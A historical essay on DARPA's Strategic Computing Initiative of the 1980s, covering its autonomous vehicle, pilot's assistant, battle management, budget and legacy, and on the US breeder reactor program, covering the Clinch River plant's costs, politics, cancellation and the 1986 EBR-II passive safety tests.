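The Defense Science Board endorsed the initiative's applications in December 1984, but two of its panel members dissented in part. One was Fred Brooks, who believed engineers could write the software for Reagan's missile shield but was less hopeful about AI. He feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that weren't ready to be solved. He recommended powerful small computers instead, which the market was already improving, and this turned out to be very good advice.

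### What the three applications did

Each application was for one of the armed services.

| Application | Target in 1983 | Best result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle, for the Army | Drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | 20 km/h on a 10 km test road; in 1987, a cross-country drive on a route it chose itself | DARPA cancelled it in April 1988 |
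| Pilot's Associate, for the Air Force | Help a pilot with navigation, faults, tactics and planning, in real time | Simulator demonstrations in 1988 and 1989 | Ended in about 1991 without reaching an aircraft |
| Battle management, for the Navy | Work out enemy positions, propose and simulate strikes, and write the operations plan | Planning tools in use at Pearl Harbor by 1987 | The Navy kept the tools, which did a narrower job |

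The land vehicle was the most ambitious application. Its planners estimated that it would need an expert system that could fire 7,000 rules per second, while existing ones fired 50 to 100. Its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while ordinary computers ran 30 to 40 million. Clinton Kelly, who oversaw the applications, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He found their answers too cautious and added about 20 percent, according to an essay from the Good Science Project that draws on Roland and Shiman's interviews. The researchers objected, and they and Kelly compromised.

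Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the $10.6 million contract and worked with the University of Maryland. Their vehicle followed a road roughly like this:

1. A video camera on the roof took a picture of the road.
2. A program found the edges of the road in the picture and calculated where the center line was.
3. Another program compared the result with the previous pictures. If the new one looked wrong, it substituted a guess based on the earlier ones.
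4. The vehicle steered along the center line, or along the guess.

In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,000 meters in about 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace, and relied on guesses for about 15 percent of the way. That November it reached 10 km/h using a laser scanner and no guesses, and in 1986 it reached 20 km/h. Its behavior could still change considerably from one day to the next because of a change in the light or a shadow on the road. The company had hoped that a single vision program would cope with most conditions, but it began to look as if the vehicle would need many.

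The company spent most of its time on demonstrations and ran 400 tests in the two months before one of them. For another demonstration, a contractor wrote an obstacle-avoidance program that worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot. After the November 1987 demonstration, Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told a review panel that the project was "too much demo-driven". Herbert York had made the same complaint about the nuclear aircraft. DARPA dropped the milestones and then the vehicle. The Army had never asked for the vehicle, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white.

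The Pilot's Associate consisted of five expert systems for planning the mission, monitoring the aircraft, assessing threats, choosing tactics and talking to the pilot. Lockheed led one team and McDonnell another, and each company paid half of its own costs, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter. In March 1988 Lockheed's version handled a stuck fuel valve, replanned a mission and advised a simulated pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. The slow speed alone did not doom the project, because DARPA correctly expected faster computers within a few years.

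The reasoning was harder to fix. Each expert system had its own objective, so the pilot sometimes got conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers responded by giving the programs a shared chart of the pilot's likely plans and goals, which helped the programs infer what the pilot was trying to do. But the system still could not recognize certain maneuvers or predict accurately where they would leave the aircraft. In 1991, as the program was ending, two of the Air Force officers in charge wrote that it "often needed nonexistent technology".

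The battle management project went best. DARPA's contractors set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same live data the headquarters received. Naval officers used the system, and the contractors improved it in response to their complaints. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes some planning work that had taken 15 hours. A sister system went to sea in 1986, though it could not yet keep up with events in real time.

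This application succeeded partly because its users wanted it and partly because planning suits expert systems, since the facts are already in a database and the system does not have to interpret images. It still fell short of the 1983 plan, in which DARPA wanted a general-purpose expert system that programmers could adapt to any of the applications by adding new rules. Roland and Shiman conclude that researchers never managed to combine the necessary abilities, such as reasoning with uncertain information, in one reusable program.

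### The budget, and what the cuts hit

DARPA's accounts, which Roland obtained through a freedom of information request, add up to $1,000,417,775.68. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives federal spending on AI research with and without Strategic Computing, and the difference between the two gives yearly figures for the first half of the program. The conversion to 2020 dollars uses the GDP deflator.

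| Year | Strategic Computing | In 2020 dollars | Other federal AI research | All federal AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $49 million | $105 million | $57 million | $106 million |
| 1985 | $63 million | $131 million | $94 million | $157 million |
| 1986 | $116 million | $237 million | $136 million | $252 million |
| 1987 | $92 million | $183 million | $165 million | $257 million |
| 1988 | $115 million | $221 million | $159 million | $274 million |

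The 1984 figure is almost the whole first-year budget of about $50 million. These totals therefore probably count the program's spending on chips and parallel computers as AI research, which overstates AI's funding.

Spending never reached the $150 million a year that the plan had expected by this stage. At the end of 1985 Congress cut military research, and DARPA lost $47.5 million (Salisbury, 2020, *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*). The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act then required automatic cuts across the government. Reagan exempted military personnel and the Strategic Defense Initiative, so the rest of the Pentagon had to take larger cuts. The missile defense program had already taken over DARPA's work on gallium arsenide, a radiation-resistant chip material, which had been the main project in the pyramid's chip layer.

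The people in charge were also losing confidence in the program. Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left in 1985. Saul Amarel, who succeeded Kahn, thought general-purpose AI had been too ambitious a goal from the start. Jack Schwartz, who took over in late 1987, didn't believe anyone could coordinate so many technologies at once. He preferred to fund work that was already advancing quickly, which expert systems were not. DARPA's funding for basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988.

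People in the field remember the late 1980s as an "AI winter", the second after the lean years of the 1970s. Federal funding was still rising slowly up to 1988, although inflation used up most of the increase. The market fell more sharply. Several companies sold expensive computers designed to run LISP, the programming language that AI researchers preferred, and DARPA had bought such machines for its researchers. Then ordinary workstations from Sun and others became fast enough to do the same work for less, and the LISP machine industry disappeared. Companies that had bought expert systems found them brittle, because a small change in knowledge or practice could make their rules obsolete. Federal funding fell later, with the DARPA budget line for its remaining basic AI research dropping from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

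The program's own budget line held up much better than its goal. If the yearly figures are comparable with DARPA's accounts, about $565 million remained for 1989 to 1993, an average of $113 million a year, which is a little over 80 percent of the 1986 peak after inflation.

### From machine intelligence to fast computers

Stephen Squires ran the program's work on parallel computers, which did well. By the late 1980s he was aiming for a machine that could perform a trillion operations per second, and Roland and Shiman think he had come to treat speed as an end in itself. There was also a technical reason the money drifted toward scientific computing.

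The speed gained from a parallel computer depends on how much of the work can be divided among its processors. If half of a job has to run step by step, a thousand processors finish it only twice as fast as one does. If 99.9 percent can be divided, they finish it about 500 times as fast. Weather forecasting divides well because each processor can take one block of the atmosphere and swap results with its neighbors after each time step. An expert system often needs the result of one rule before it can select the next, so its work is hard to divide. Kahn had described this difficulty in a draft of May 1983. As a result, most of the AI software could not make good use of the fast machines when they arrived.

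The change of goal took about six years. In 1987 a committee of federal agencies published a strategy for high-performance computing. A plan followed in 1989, with the stated purpose of solving "grand challenges" such as modeling the weather. DARPA's managers drafted a second phase of Strategic Computing but never released it, and after 1988 they stopped mentioning the program to Congress. In June 1991 DARPA split its computing office into separate offices for software and hardware. That December President Bush signed the High Performance Computing Act, which Senator Al Gore had championed. The Strategic Computing account closed on 30 June 1993.

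The administration asked for $638 million for high-performance computing across all agencies in fiscal 1992. If all of that counts as the successor to Strategic Computing, the request was about 450 percent of the program's 1986 peak in constant dollars. But other agencies were already doing much of that work, and the request was only $149 million higher than the previous year's budget. If only research toward general machine intelligence counts, almost none of the peak funding remained.

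The Strategic Computing Initiative was both a failure and a case of mission substitution. The program never achieved machine intelligence, and its managers moved the money to a goal that suited their best results. In missile defense, the mission changed because a large organization needed a reason to exist. DARPA has no laboratories to keep busy and would have survived anyway, but a few determined managers found a new purpose for the program's budget and contracts. The new goal, a trillion operations per second, was at least easy to check, and an Intel supercomputer passed it in December 1996.

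In May 1993 GAO criticized DARPA for concentrating the new program on hardware while the software for parallel machines was still too primitive to make them useful, and for favoring the companies Intel and Thinking Machines. DARPA removed Squires from his post that August.

### Chips for students, and companies without customers

One of the most useful survivors was MOSIS, a chip-making service. In the 1970s a university researcher had no practical way to get a chip design made, because a factory run was far too expensive for a single design. Conway and Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, had worked out simple standard rules for laying out circuits. Conway then arranged for students to send designs over DARPA's computer network, and in 1979 Kahn agreed to fund the idea as a permanent service at the University of Southern California. The staff combined many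 designs on one silicon wafer, had a commercial factory make it, cut it up and sent the chips back. As an invented example, if a run cost $50,000, fifty designs could share it for $1,000 each.

Strategic Computing paid for MOSIS as part of the pyramid's bottom layer. The service never became a commercial business, and DARPA went on supporting it as a public good. It trained chip designers regardless of how AI fared. But MOSIS predated the initiative, which can take credit only for sustaining it.

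The parallel computers have a more mixed record. The best known was the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis designed and Thinking Machines built with DARPA's support. Early versions had thousands of very simple processors. Ninety percent of the company's computers went to federal agencies or defense contractors, according to *Computer technology*, John Alic's 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994 and then continued as a software business.

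Intel also built a parallel machine with DARPA's help, and in May 1991 a version with 128 processors beat a speed record that the Connection Machine had set two months earlier. Intel could treat the project as a sideline, whereas Thinking Machines had little other business. Some observers think DARPA's support hurt Thinking Machines by keeping it from ordinary customers for too long. That is plausible, though a company selling computers this hard to program might have failed sooner without DARPA. Parallel computing survived, and today's supercomputers all use very large numbers of processors.

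### A fair test for speech recognition

The Initiative's most influential legacy may be a way of testing. DARPA had funded speech recognition once before, for five years from 1971, at about $3 million a year. The best system, Harpy, came close to the targets and may have met them. But nobody had fully settled beforehand how to run the tests. People at DARPA and in the field argued about whether the program had succeeded, and DARPA ended it.

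When Strategic Computing restarted the work in 1984, DARPA and its researchers agreed on the tests in advance. The National Bureau of Standards, a government measurement laboratory, helped run an evaluation every year. Tests of this kind generally work as follows:

1. Every group gets the same recordings, with correct transcripts, to develop its program.
2. The organizers hold back other recordings that no group has heard.
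3. Each group runs its program on the held-back recordings and hands in the results.
4. The organizers score everybody by the same rule.

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says 100 words and the program gets five wrong, leaves out two and inserts one, the rate is 8 percent.

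The tests drew in groups that had no DARPA contract, including AT&T and Cambridge University. Everyone could see which methods worked, so the good ones spread quickly and soon reached commercial products. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system recognized 1,000 words in real time with over 90 percent accuracy. Dragon Systems, whose founders had worked in the 1970s program, later won DARPA contracts and in 1997 sold a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

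The National Research Council also reports a criticism that a single yearly score may have narrowed the range of methods people tried. An idea that might succeed in ten years scores poorly this year. That is a real drawback, but the lack of an agreed test in the 1970s program led to an argument that nobody could settle. Much of today's machine-learning research uses the same arrangement of shared training data, hidden test data and a common score.

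### The cheaper robot

In 1985 Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, began to doubt that Martin Marietta would have time to try out new ideas between demonstrations of its land vehicle. He also wanted to see what a university could do with much less money. Carnegie Mellon got $1.2 million for two vehicles called NavLab, which had room for the computers and the graduate students fixing the programs.

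NavLab had no yearly speed target, so it could drive slowly. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student, published a different method for steering it. He trained a small neural network, a program that adjusts its own settings to fit examples, on about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, instead of writing rules for finding a road's edges. At first the network did about as well as the hand-written methods. By 1990 it was ready for the highway. In 1995 a later system of his steered a NavLab for 98 percent of a trip across the United States, while the people on board worked the pedals.

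The best result in robot driving came from a side contract that cost a fraction of the main one, and from a method that the 1983 plan did not emphasize. This does not mean that DARPA should have funded only NavLab, because Ohlander looked for an alternative in response to Martin Marietta's troubles, and Carnegie Mellon supplied some of its software to both vehicles.

### Did one planner repay it all?

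The program's defenders often mention the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped military planners decide which ships and aircraft should carry which people and supplies, and when. Roland and Shiman write that its contribution to the 1991 Gulf War "is said to" have justified everything the initiative spent on AI. A stronger claim is that DART repaid all the money DARPA had put into AI over thirty years.

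The timing makes both versions hard to believe, at least for the war itself. According to the encyclopedia article *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, the contractors formally proposed the project in November 1990, built a prototype in eight weeks, and delivered it as Operation Desert Storm began. By then, in mid-January 1991, the buildup had been under way since August, and most of the troops and much of their equipment were already in the region.

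DARPA spent about $735 million on AI from 1984 to 1988 alone, by the National Research Council's figures. To repay that sum during the Gulf War's roughly six weeks of fighting, DART would have had to save some $17 million a day. It could have gone on saving money while the troops came home and in later operations, but Roland and Shiman give no figures when they repeat the claim that it repaid DARPA's investment in AI.

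The supply effort does not appear to have been well planned. Route Fifty's *Problems in first Gulf War spurred new system* (2003) quotes a 1992 GAO report that found thousands of 40-foot containers stuck at the ports. The paperwork for many of them listed only "general cargo", and units that hadn't received their supplies ordered them again. DART did not track the contents of containers, so it could not have prevented much of the waste in the supply effort.

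DART was useful, and the military kept using it. The prototype took only eight weeks, which would have been very difficult without years of earlier research on planning software. DART's savings could have covered its own development cost many times over. The larger claim might be true over a decade or more, but supporting it requires an estimate of what the military would have spent without DART, and the people who repeat the claim don't offer one.

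### The critics, and the safety rules that nobody wrote

The loudest critics were the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of an electronic discussion among researchers at Xerox in 1981 and incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan's missile defense speech. *Computing, research, and war* notes that the military had paid for most AI research for decades but had not tied it to specific products until the 1980s. A researcher who took military money to improve a vision program in 1975 could think of the work as science, but by 1985 the same program was part of the development schedule for an Army vehicle.

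The group objected on moral grounds to machines that could kill without a human decision. Officially, the land vehicle was only a scout, but critics expected the Army to put a gun on it. They asked who would write its rules of engagement and whether it could recognize a child. They also objected that AI was too unreliable to trust with weapons, especially nuclear ones. Severo Ornstein, one of the group's leaders, and his co-authors wrote in 1984 that the plan combined "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and a tendency to exaggerate.

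The program's critics were right about the technology. The vehicle that couldn't cope with shadows and the cockpit programs that contradicted each other are good evidence for their case. Unreliable AI could still be a reason to worry about robot soldiers, because armies sometimes field unreliable weapons and Cooper's timelines put pressure on everybody to show something that moved. Roland and Shiman add that the critics' opposition improved the program's reputation in the Pentagon, where some officers found the idea of walking war machines attractive.

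The program left almost no safety norms. It produced no rule about how much a machine may decide, and no required test that AI software had to pass before the military could use it. The speech tests were a standard practice, but they measured accuracy and did not limit what anyone could build. The managers of the Pilot's Associate warned in 1991 that nobody had good methods for checking that an expert system would behave correctly, but their program ended before it had to solve the problem. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, nineteen years after Strategic Computing closed.

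The main reason is probably that nothing dangerous ever entered service. The nuclear aircraft's radioactive exhaust had given health officers in Idaho a reason to step in. Strategic Computing's vehicle drove around a test track at the speed of a bicycle, and it hurt nobody and contaminated no ground, so regulators had no reason to get involved. The critics had worried mainly about nuclear war, and they moved on as that fear faded.

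### How bad a failure was it?

Roland and Shiman say the program failed "for want of connection", meaning that its layers never came together as Kahn and Cooper had promised. They also say that it probably spent its money as effectively as any government research program, and better than most. In the end, they see it as funding for computer science under an ambitious label.

Other assessments of the program differ. Salisbury acknowledges progress in speech and language but considers it small relative to the program's cost and promises. Alic thinks it is misleading to call the program a failure, because it mixed research with development and useful results could take decades to appear, as they did with the internet. The Good Science Project argues that even the land vehicle was useful, because testing it on a real road showed vision researchers what their methods couldn't do. The National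 Research Council calls the returns on public investment in AI "clearly enormous", but that judgment covers four decades of funding, and work on its best example, speech recognition, began long before 1983.

The initiative plainly failed to reach its goal, and the budget cuts were not the main cause. Another $47.5 million would not have made expert systems less brittle or given the land vehicle a computer hundreds of times faster. The AI systems that could eventually see, understand speech and reason were trained on enormous amounts of data, using computers vastly more powerful than any DARPA could have bought in 1990.

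Few of the survivors came from the center of the plan. MOSIS and speech recognition were older than the initiative, NavLab was a side contract, and DART was a late addition. The general-purpose expert system was close to the center of the plan, but nobody built one. This supports Kahn's view that DARPA should have funded a broad base and waited to see what came out of it. But Congress funded Cooper's version, and it is far from clear that Kahn's would have received anything like a billion dollars.

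Strategic Computing's broad base also lacked network research at first. Kahn had made his name in computer networks and considered them central to his plan, but the manager responsible, Barry Leiner, kept network research out of the program. By the time it was added, in the late 1980s, the National Science Foundation had taken the lead in government support for networks. Jonathan Bowen, reviewing the history in Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), notes that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web in the same years with virtually no financial support.

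## The American breeder reactor program and Clinch River

Breeder reactors could be built, unlike the machines that Strategic Computing promised. In December 1951 an experimental breeder in Idaho lit four light bulbs, and by 1953 its operators had shown that it was turning uranium into plutonium. The government then spent thirty years preparing for a commercial breeder industry that never appeared. GAO (1982) put spending on the program from 1966 through fiscal 1981 at about $6 billion. Work on the Clinch River plant in Tennessee, which was supposed to open the way to commercial breeders, ended with a cleared site and some warehouses full of parts.

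### Breeding plutonium

An ordinary reactor also turns some uranium-238 into plutonium, but it has too few spare neutrons to make as much fuel as it uses. Plutonium releases an average of about 2.1 neutrons for each slow neutron it absorbs, counting the absorptions that don't split the atom. One must continue the chain reaction and another must replace the plutonium atom, and the remaining 0.1 is too little to make up for neutrons that are lost. With fast neutrons the average is about 2.5, which leaves 0.5, so most breeder designs keep their neutrons fast.

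Fast neutrons are much less likely than slow ones to split a nucleus, so the fuel has to be richer. Fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction, makes up more than 20 percent of a breeder's core, compared with 4 or 5 percent in an ordinary reactor. A blanket of uranium-238 surrounds the core and absorbs the neutrons that escape. Clinch River's designers expected the reactor to make 124 atoms of plutonium for every 100 it used.

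Water can't cool such a reactor because its hydrogen slows neutrons. The core is also small for its power, so the coolant has to carry heat away efficiently. Liquid sodium does this well and boils only at 883°C, so it can stay liquid at low pressure and a leak doesn't flash into steam. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and in a power station only a thin metal wall separates it from the water it heats to make steam. The Navy tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf* in the 1950s. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program, replaced the reactor and called the type "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair.

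The new plutonium is useless until the used fuel is dissolved and the plutonium separated out, a process called reprocessing. Efimenko, O'Hara and Laue write in *World status of fast reactor development* that "a breeder without reprocessing is not a breeder." Reprocessing is also the source of the weapons problem, because separated plutonium can be used in a bomb.

### Why uranium looked scarce, and why it wasn't

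In 1944 Manhattan Project scientists estimated that the world's fissile uranium could supply American electricity for only a year and a half. Prospectors found far more uranium in the 1950s, but forecasts of demand grew too. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission projected about 2,000 gigawatts of American nuclear power by 2008. It thought the country's uranium could support fewer than 1,000 gigawatts of ordinary reactors, so breeders would have to supply the rest.

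Forecasters had expected the United States to have 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2008, but the actual figure was about 100. Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009) point out in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* that 2,000 gigawatts would have produced about four times all the electricity Americans used that year. The forecasters had mostly extended a trend. Electricity use had been doubling about every ten years, which would increase it eightfold in thirty. After the oil shock of 1973, prices rose and growth fell to 2 or 3 percent a year, a rate that roughly doubles use in thirty years. Utilities cancelled reactors. Meanwhile, the higher uranium price of the mid-1970s led to new prospecting, which found rich deposits in Canada and Australia.

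A rough calculation shows how badly this hurt the breeder. A one-gigawatt ordinary reactor needs about 180 tonnes of natural uranium a year. At $130 per kilogram, that adds about 0.3 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. A breeder saves nearly all of that but costs more to build. Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010), in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, write that few people still expected the extra cost to be less than 25 percent, or about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity. If the owner pays 10 percent a year on that amount and the plant runs 90 percent of the time, the extra cost is about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Uranium would have to cost more than $500 per kilogram for the breeder to break even, even if reprocessing were free. Apart from two peaks, in the late 1970s and after 2005, the price had stayed under $50.

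These writers are longtime critics of plutonium fuel, and one of the eight contributors to the 2010 volume rejects its pessimism about breeders. But the Department of Energy, which sponsored the program, had similar numbers. A 1980 department study found that breeders would break even at a uranium price of $180 to $300 per pound, according to *The Clinch River Folly* (England, 1982), a Heritage Foundation paper. The department expected uranium to cost $48 per pound in 1995, according to *Perils of Clinch River* (Science, 1982).

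### A demonstration plant for $400 million

On 4 June 1971 President Nixon made the breeder the top priority of his energy program and promised a successful demonstration by 1980. Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel compare this to Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing and say that bringing the breeder to market quickly had become "a national mission". Nixon may not have believed the economic case himself. David Freeman, an adviser, recalled a White House meeting on the breeder a few weeks before Congress refused to pay for a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted. By his account, Nixon asked the Commission's chairman whether the breeder was another project like the airliner. The chairman said it certainly was not, and Nixon answered that they were going ahead anyway. The story comes from *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019), a memoir by a well-placed but partisan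 source who worked for years to kill the project.

The plant was to produce 350 megawatts of electricity. The Commission would build it with a group of utilities, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, would run it. The utilities pledged $257 million and, apart from interest, did not increase that amount as the estimated cost rose.

| Date | Estimated total cost | Utilities' $257 million as a share |
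|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $400 million | 64% |
| 1972 | $699 million | 37% |
| 1974 | $1.7 billion | 15% |
| 1977 | $2.2 billion | 12% |
| End of 1980 | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| September 1983 | over $4 billion | 6% |

Inflation explains part of the rise. Prices a little more than doubled between 1972 and 1983, which would have raised $699 million to about $1.5 billion. The project's supporters could also blame delays caused by its opponents, but the biggest jump came in 1974, before any president had opposed the plant, when engineers replaced the manufacturers' rough concepts with a detailed design.

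The plant's start date also slipped, from 1979 in the 1972 forecast to 1990 in the 1983 forecast. Sokolski plotted the official forecasts for the *Congressional Record* and found that the plant was always seven years and at least $2.1 billion from completion. The cost figure can't be right for 1971, when the whole plant was expected to cost $400 million, but the seven years match the 1972 and 1983 forecasts.

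### How it survived a president

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium that the United States had helped it to separate. Brazil, Pakistan and South Korea had arranged to buy reprocessing plants. In October 1976 President Ford said that reprocessing should not go ahead until the world could control the risk of proliferation. In the spring of 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and suspended the licensing of Clinch River, hoping that other countries would do the same.

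Congress voted money for the plant anyway. Carter vetoed the authorizing bill on 5 November 1977, the first veto of his presidency. In the White House's veto message, *Veto—S. 1811* (1977), he called the plant "technically obsolete and economically unsound" and noted that forecasts of nuclear power for the year 2000 had fallen by two-thirds since 1970. The project still survived because another bill contained $80 million for it. Carter signed that bill in March 1978 and announced that he would use the money to finish the design and then end the project.

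Three days later the head of GAO told the energy secretary that this would be illegal, because the law that authorized Clinch River allowed spending only on designing, building and operating a breeder. He warned that any official who approved a payment for closing the project would have to repay the money personally (GAO 1978). So the government went on ordering components for a plant it was not allowed to start building and did not want. Carter later complained that this cost $15 million a month.

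Clinch River's supporters had different reasons for backing it. Tennessee's members of Congress, including Al Gore, wanted the jobs, and one of them, Howard Baker, became Senate majority leader in 1981. Members from Idaho and Washington, where the government had large reactor sites, supported nuclear research in general. Utilities and reactor makers saw the plant as a test of whether the federal government would support nuclear power. According to Sokolski, a majority of House members had accepted public works for their districts in exchange for their votes. He doesn't list them, and some probably believed in breeders, but the plant did survive several votes it should have lost on economic grounds.

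Reagan supported the plant and restarted its licensing in 1981, although his budget director, David Stockman, had opposed the plant as a congressman. Time's *Clinch River* reported $228 million for it in a budget full of cuts. In September 1982 bulldozers began to clear the site.

### The vote of October 1983

The project narrowly survived in the Senate, by 48 votes to 46 in November 1981 and by 49 to 48 in December 1982. Conservatives then turned against it. Sokolski, then a young researcher at the Heritage Foundation, had been testifying against the plant while his employer supported it. When the foundation's research director asked him to explain himself, Sokolski asked why Heritage was backing an enormous public works project in the home state of Howard Baker, whom Heritage disliked. Heritage changed its position within days. Southern Exposure's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Bagged* (1984)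 lists the resulting coalition, which included Heritage, the National Taxpayers Union, Ralph Nader's Congress Watch, the Sierra Club and the Machinists Union.

Environmentalists' fears about plutonium and Carter's warnings about weapons had not stopped the plant. Its cost was easier to attack. GAO found in December 1982 that the official estimate left out the plutonium needed to fuel the reactor. England had put that at up to $1 billion if it came from the weapons program, against $10 million in the original estimate. A safety problem also came up late. Energy officials showed congressional aides a film in which hot sodium touched concrete, which contains water, and the concrete exploded. A steel liner would have added hundreds of millions of dollars. An aide who had worked for a supporter of the plant told Sokolski that the film changed several votes.

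Congress then told the Department of Energy to find private money. The department proposed that investors put up $825 million, with the government guaranteeing their return. The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Financing Plans for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) calculated that this would cost the government almost $250 million more, in present value, than paying for the plant directly. Shareholders would earn about 37 percent a year after tax and carry virtually no risk.

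On the morning of 26 October 1983, Baker told the Senate that "we have said everything we know, and maybe a little more" about Clinch River. The Senate then voted 56 to 40 against the funding. Sokolski writes that all sixteen deciding votes came from former supporters. The opponents had gained eight votes since the vote ten months earlier.

By then the government and the utilities had spent about $1.7 billion. The design was more than 95 percent complete, and components finished or on order made up about two-thirds of the purchasing budget. Congress had been willing to fund the plant for years, and it would very likely have paid another $2.5 billion to finish it if uranium had been scarce and expensive. The project therefore ended mainly because the plant was not needed, and the rising cost determined when it ended.

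### A site, two reactors and some difficult fuel

TVA still owns the Clinch River site. In 2019 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved it for small reactors, and in May 2025 TVA applied to build a 300-megawatt water-cooled reactor there that runs on ordinary uranium fuel. The breeder project left TVA a riverside site that engineers had already studied for a reactor, though any large federal site nearby might have served as well.

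The Fast Flux Test Facility at Hanford, in Washington state, was a sodium-cooled reactor for testing breeder fuel that produced 400 megawatts of heat. Congress authorized it in 1967, and it began operating in 1982, a year before it lost its main purpose. It ran well for ten years. The Department of Energy then looked for other uses for it, such as making medical isotopes or tritium for weapons, but found none that would pay. This attempt at mission substitution failed even though the reactor was nearly new and had a trained staff. Workers removed the fuel and drained the sodium, and in 2013 the department decided to entomb what was left below ground.

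The 62.5-megawatt Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho, which first ran with sodium in 1963, did better. Argonne National Laboratory had designed it, and used it to develop the Integral Fast Reactor, a breeder with its own small reprocessing plant next door, which Argonne proposed in response to the cancellation of Clinch River. Argonne said the new design would be cheaper and harder to misuse for weapons. Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel doubt both claims, because the design's reprocessing looked even more expensive than the usual kind and any country that owned such a reactor would have tons of plutonium on site. Congress and the Clinton administration ended the program in 1994, and EBR-II began to shut down that September.

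The reprocessing research survived under a new name as part of a compromise with Congress, and it acquired a new purpose. In 2006 President George W. Bush proposed fast reactors that would destroy plutonium from used fuel, with reprocessing as a central part of the plan. Thirty years earlier, the same kind of reactor had been meant to breed plutonium in response to a uranium shortage. The Obama administration stopped the move to commercial plants in 2009.

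The department also used the reprocessing equipment to prepare EBR-II's fuel for disposal. The fuel pins contained a little sodium, which carried heat from the metal fuel to its steel tube. Water leaking into a waste repository would react with the sodium and release hydrogen, so the fuel can't be buried as it is. In Idaho, workers chop it up and dissolve it in a bath of molten salt, where an electric current collects the uranium and the sodium turns into a harmless salt. In 2006 the department expected to treat the remaining 2.65 tonnes of the fuel it had chosen for this process in eight years for $234 million, or about $88,000 per kilogram. Those figures left out most of the uranium from the breeders' blankets, more than 50 tonnes including the blanket of Fermi 1, a commercial breeder near Detroit that partly melted in 1966. EBR-II shut down in 1994, and the laboratory promised the state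 of Idaho to finish its work by 2035.

Some of this liability is now useful. Once diluted, the recovered uranium is still enriched enough to fuel new small reactors, whose fuel is hard to buy. The laboratory has promised about five tonnes to Oklo, a company planning a sodium-cooled reactor on the same Idaho site. EBR-II's containment dome, which the department once planned to demolish, is becoming a test building for very small reactors.

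After 1994 the United States had no fast reactor for testing fuel and metals, and American companies went to Russia for such tests. The Department of Energy therefore proposed the Versatile Test Reactor, a 300-megawatt sodium-cooled machine in Idaho, at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion to $5.8 billion. Congress provided $65 million for fiscal 2020 and $45 million for 2021, but no money after that.

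The breeder program received $481 million in fiscal 1975, about $1.8 billion in 2020 dollars. If that was close to the peak and the Versatile Test Reactor counts as the successor, funding in 2020 was less than 4 percent of its peak. The budget had begun to fall well before Clinch River was canceled. The $584 million for fiscal 1982 was only about 70 percent of the 1975 figure after inflation, even though the president supported the program.

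### The tests of 3 April 1986

The program's best-known technical result concerned safety and came after Clinch River was cancelled. Breeders had a poor reputation for safety. In 1955 the first Idaho breeder partly melted during an experiment because its fuel rods bowed inward as they heated, which raised the power further. Argonne's engineers wanted to show that a reactor could be designed so that its power fell as it heated.

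After two years of milder trials, engineers ran two tests on EBR-II on the same day, both from full power. They had altered the automatic shutdown system so that it would not respond, and the operators were to leave the control rods alone unless something went wrong.

1. In the morning they switched off the pumps that pushed sodium through the core, as if the plant had lost all its electricity. The sodium leaving the core had been at about 470°C. In the hottest part of the core that the engineers were measuring, it rose to roughly 700°C within about a minute, and then fell. The chain reaction died away, and within about ten minutes temperatures were close to normal.
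2. In the afternoon they restarted the reactor and cut off the system that carried heat away to the steam plant, while the core pumps kept running. The large pool of sodium around the core warmed by some tens of degrees, and again the reactor shut itself down.

The power drops mainly because the steel structure around the fuel expands as the sodium gets hotter, which moves the fuel assemblies slightly apart and lets more neutrons escape. Uranium-238 in the fuel also absorbs more neutrons when it is hot, which helps to stop a sudden surge of power, as a small test reactor in Arkansas had confirmed around 1970. But it absorbs fewer as the fuel cools, which tends to keep the power up. This effect is larger in oxide fuel, which Clinch River would have used, because oxide conducts heat badly and runs very hot inside, so its temperature falls a long way when the power drops. The effect was small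 in EBR-II, whose metal fuel conducts heat well. Once the chain reaction had stopped, heat from the fission products was enough to keep the sodium circulating without pumps.

Nothing melted during the tests, and the reactor ran for another eight years. Twenty-three days after the tests, a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety experiment, which made the contrast famous.

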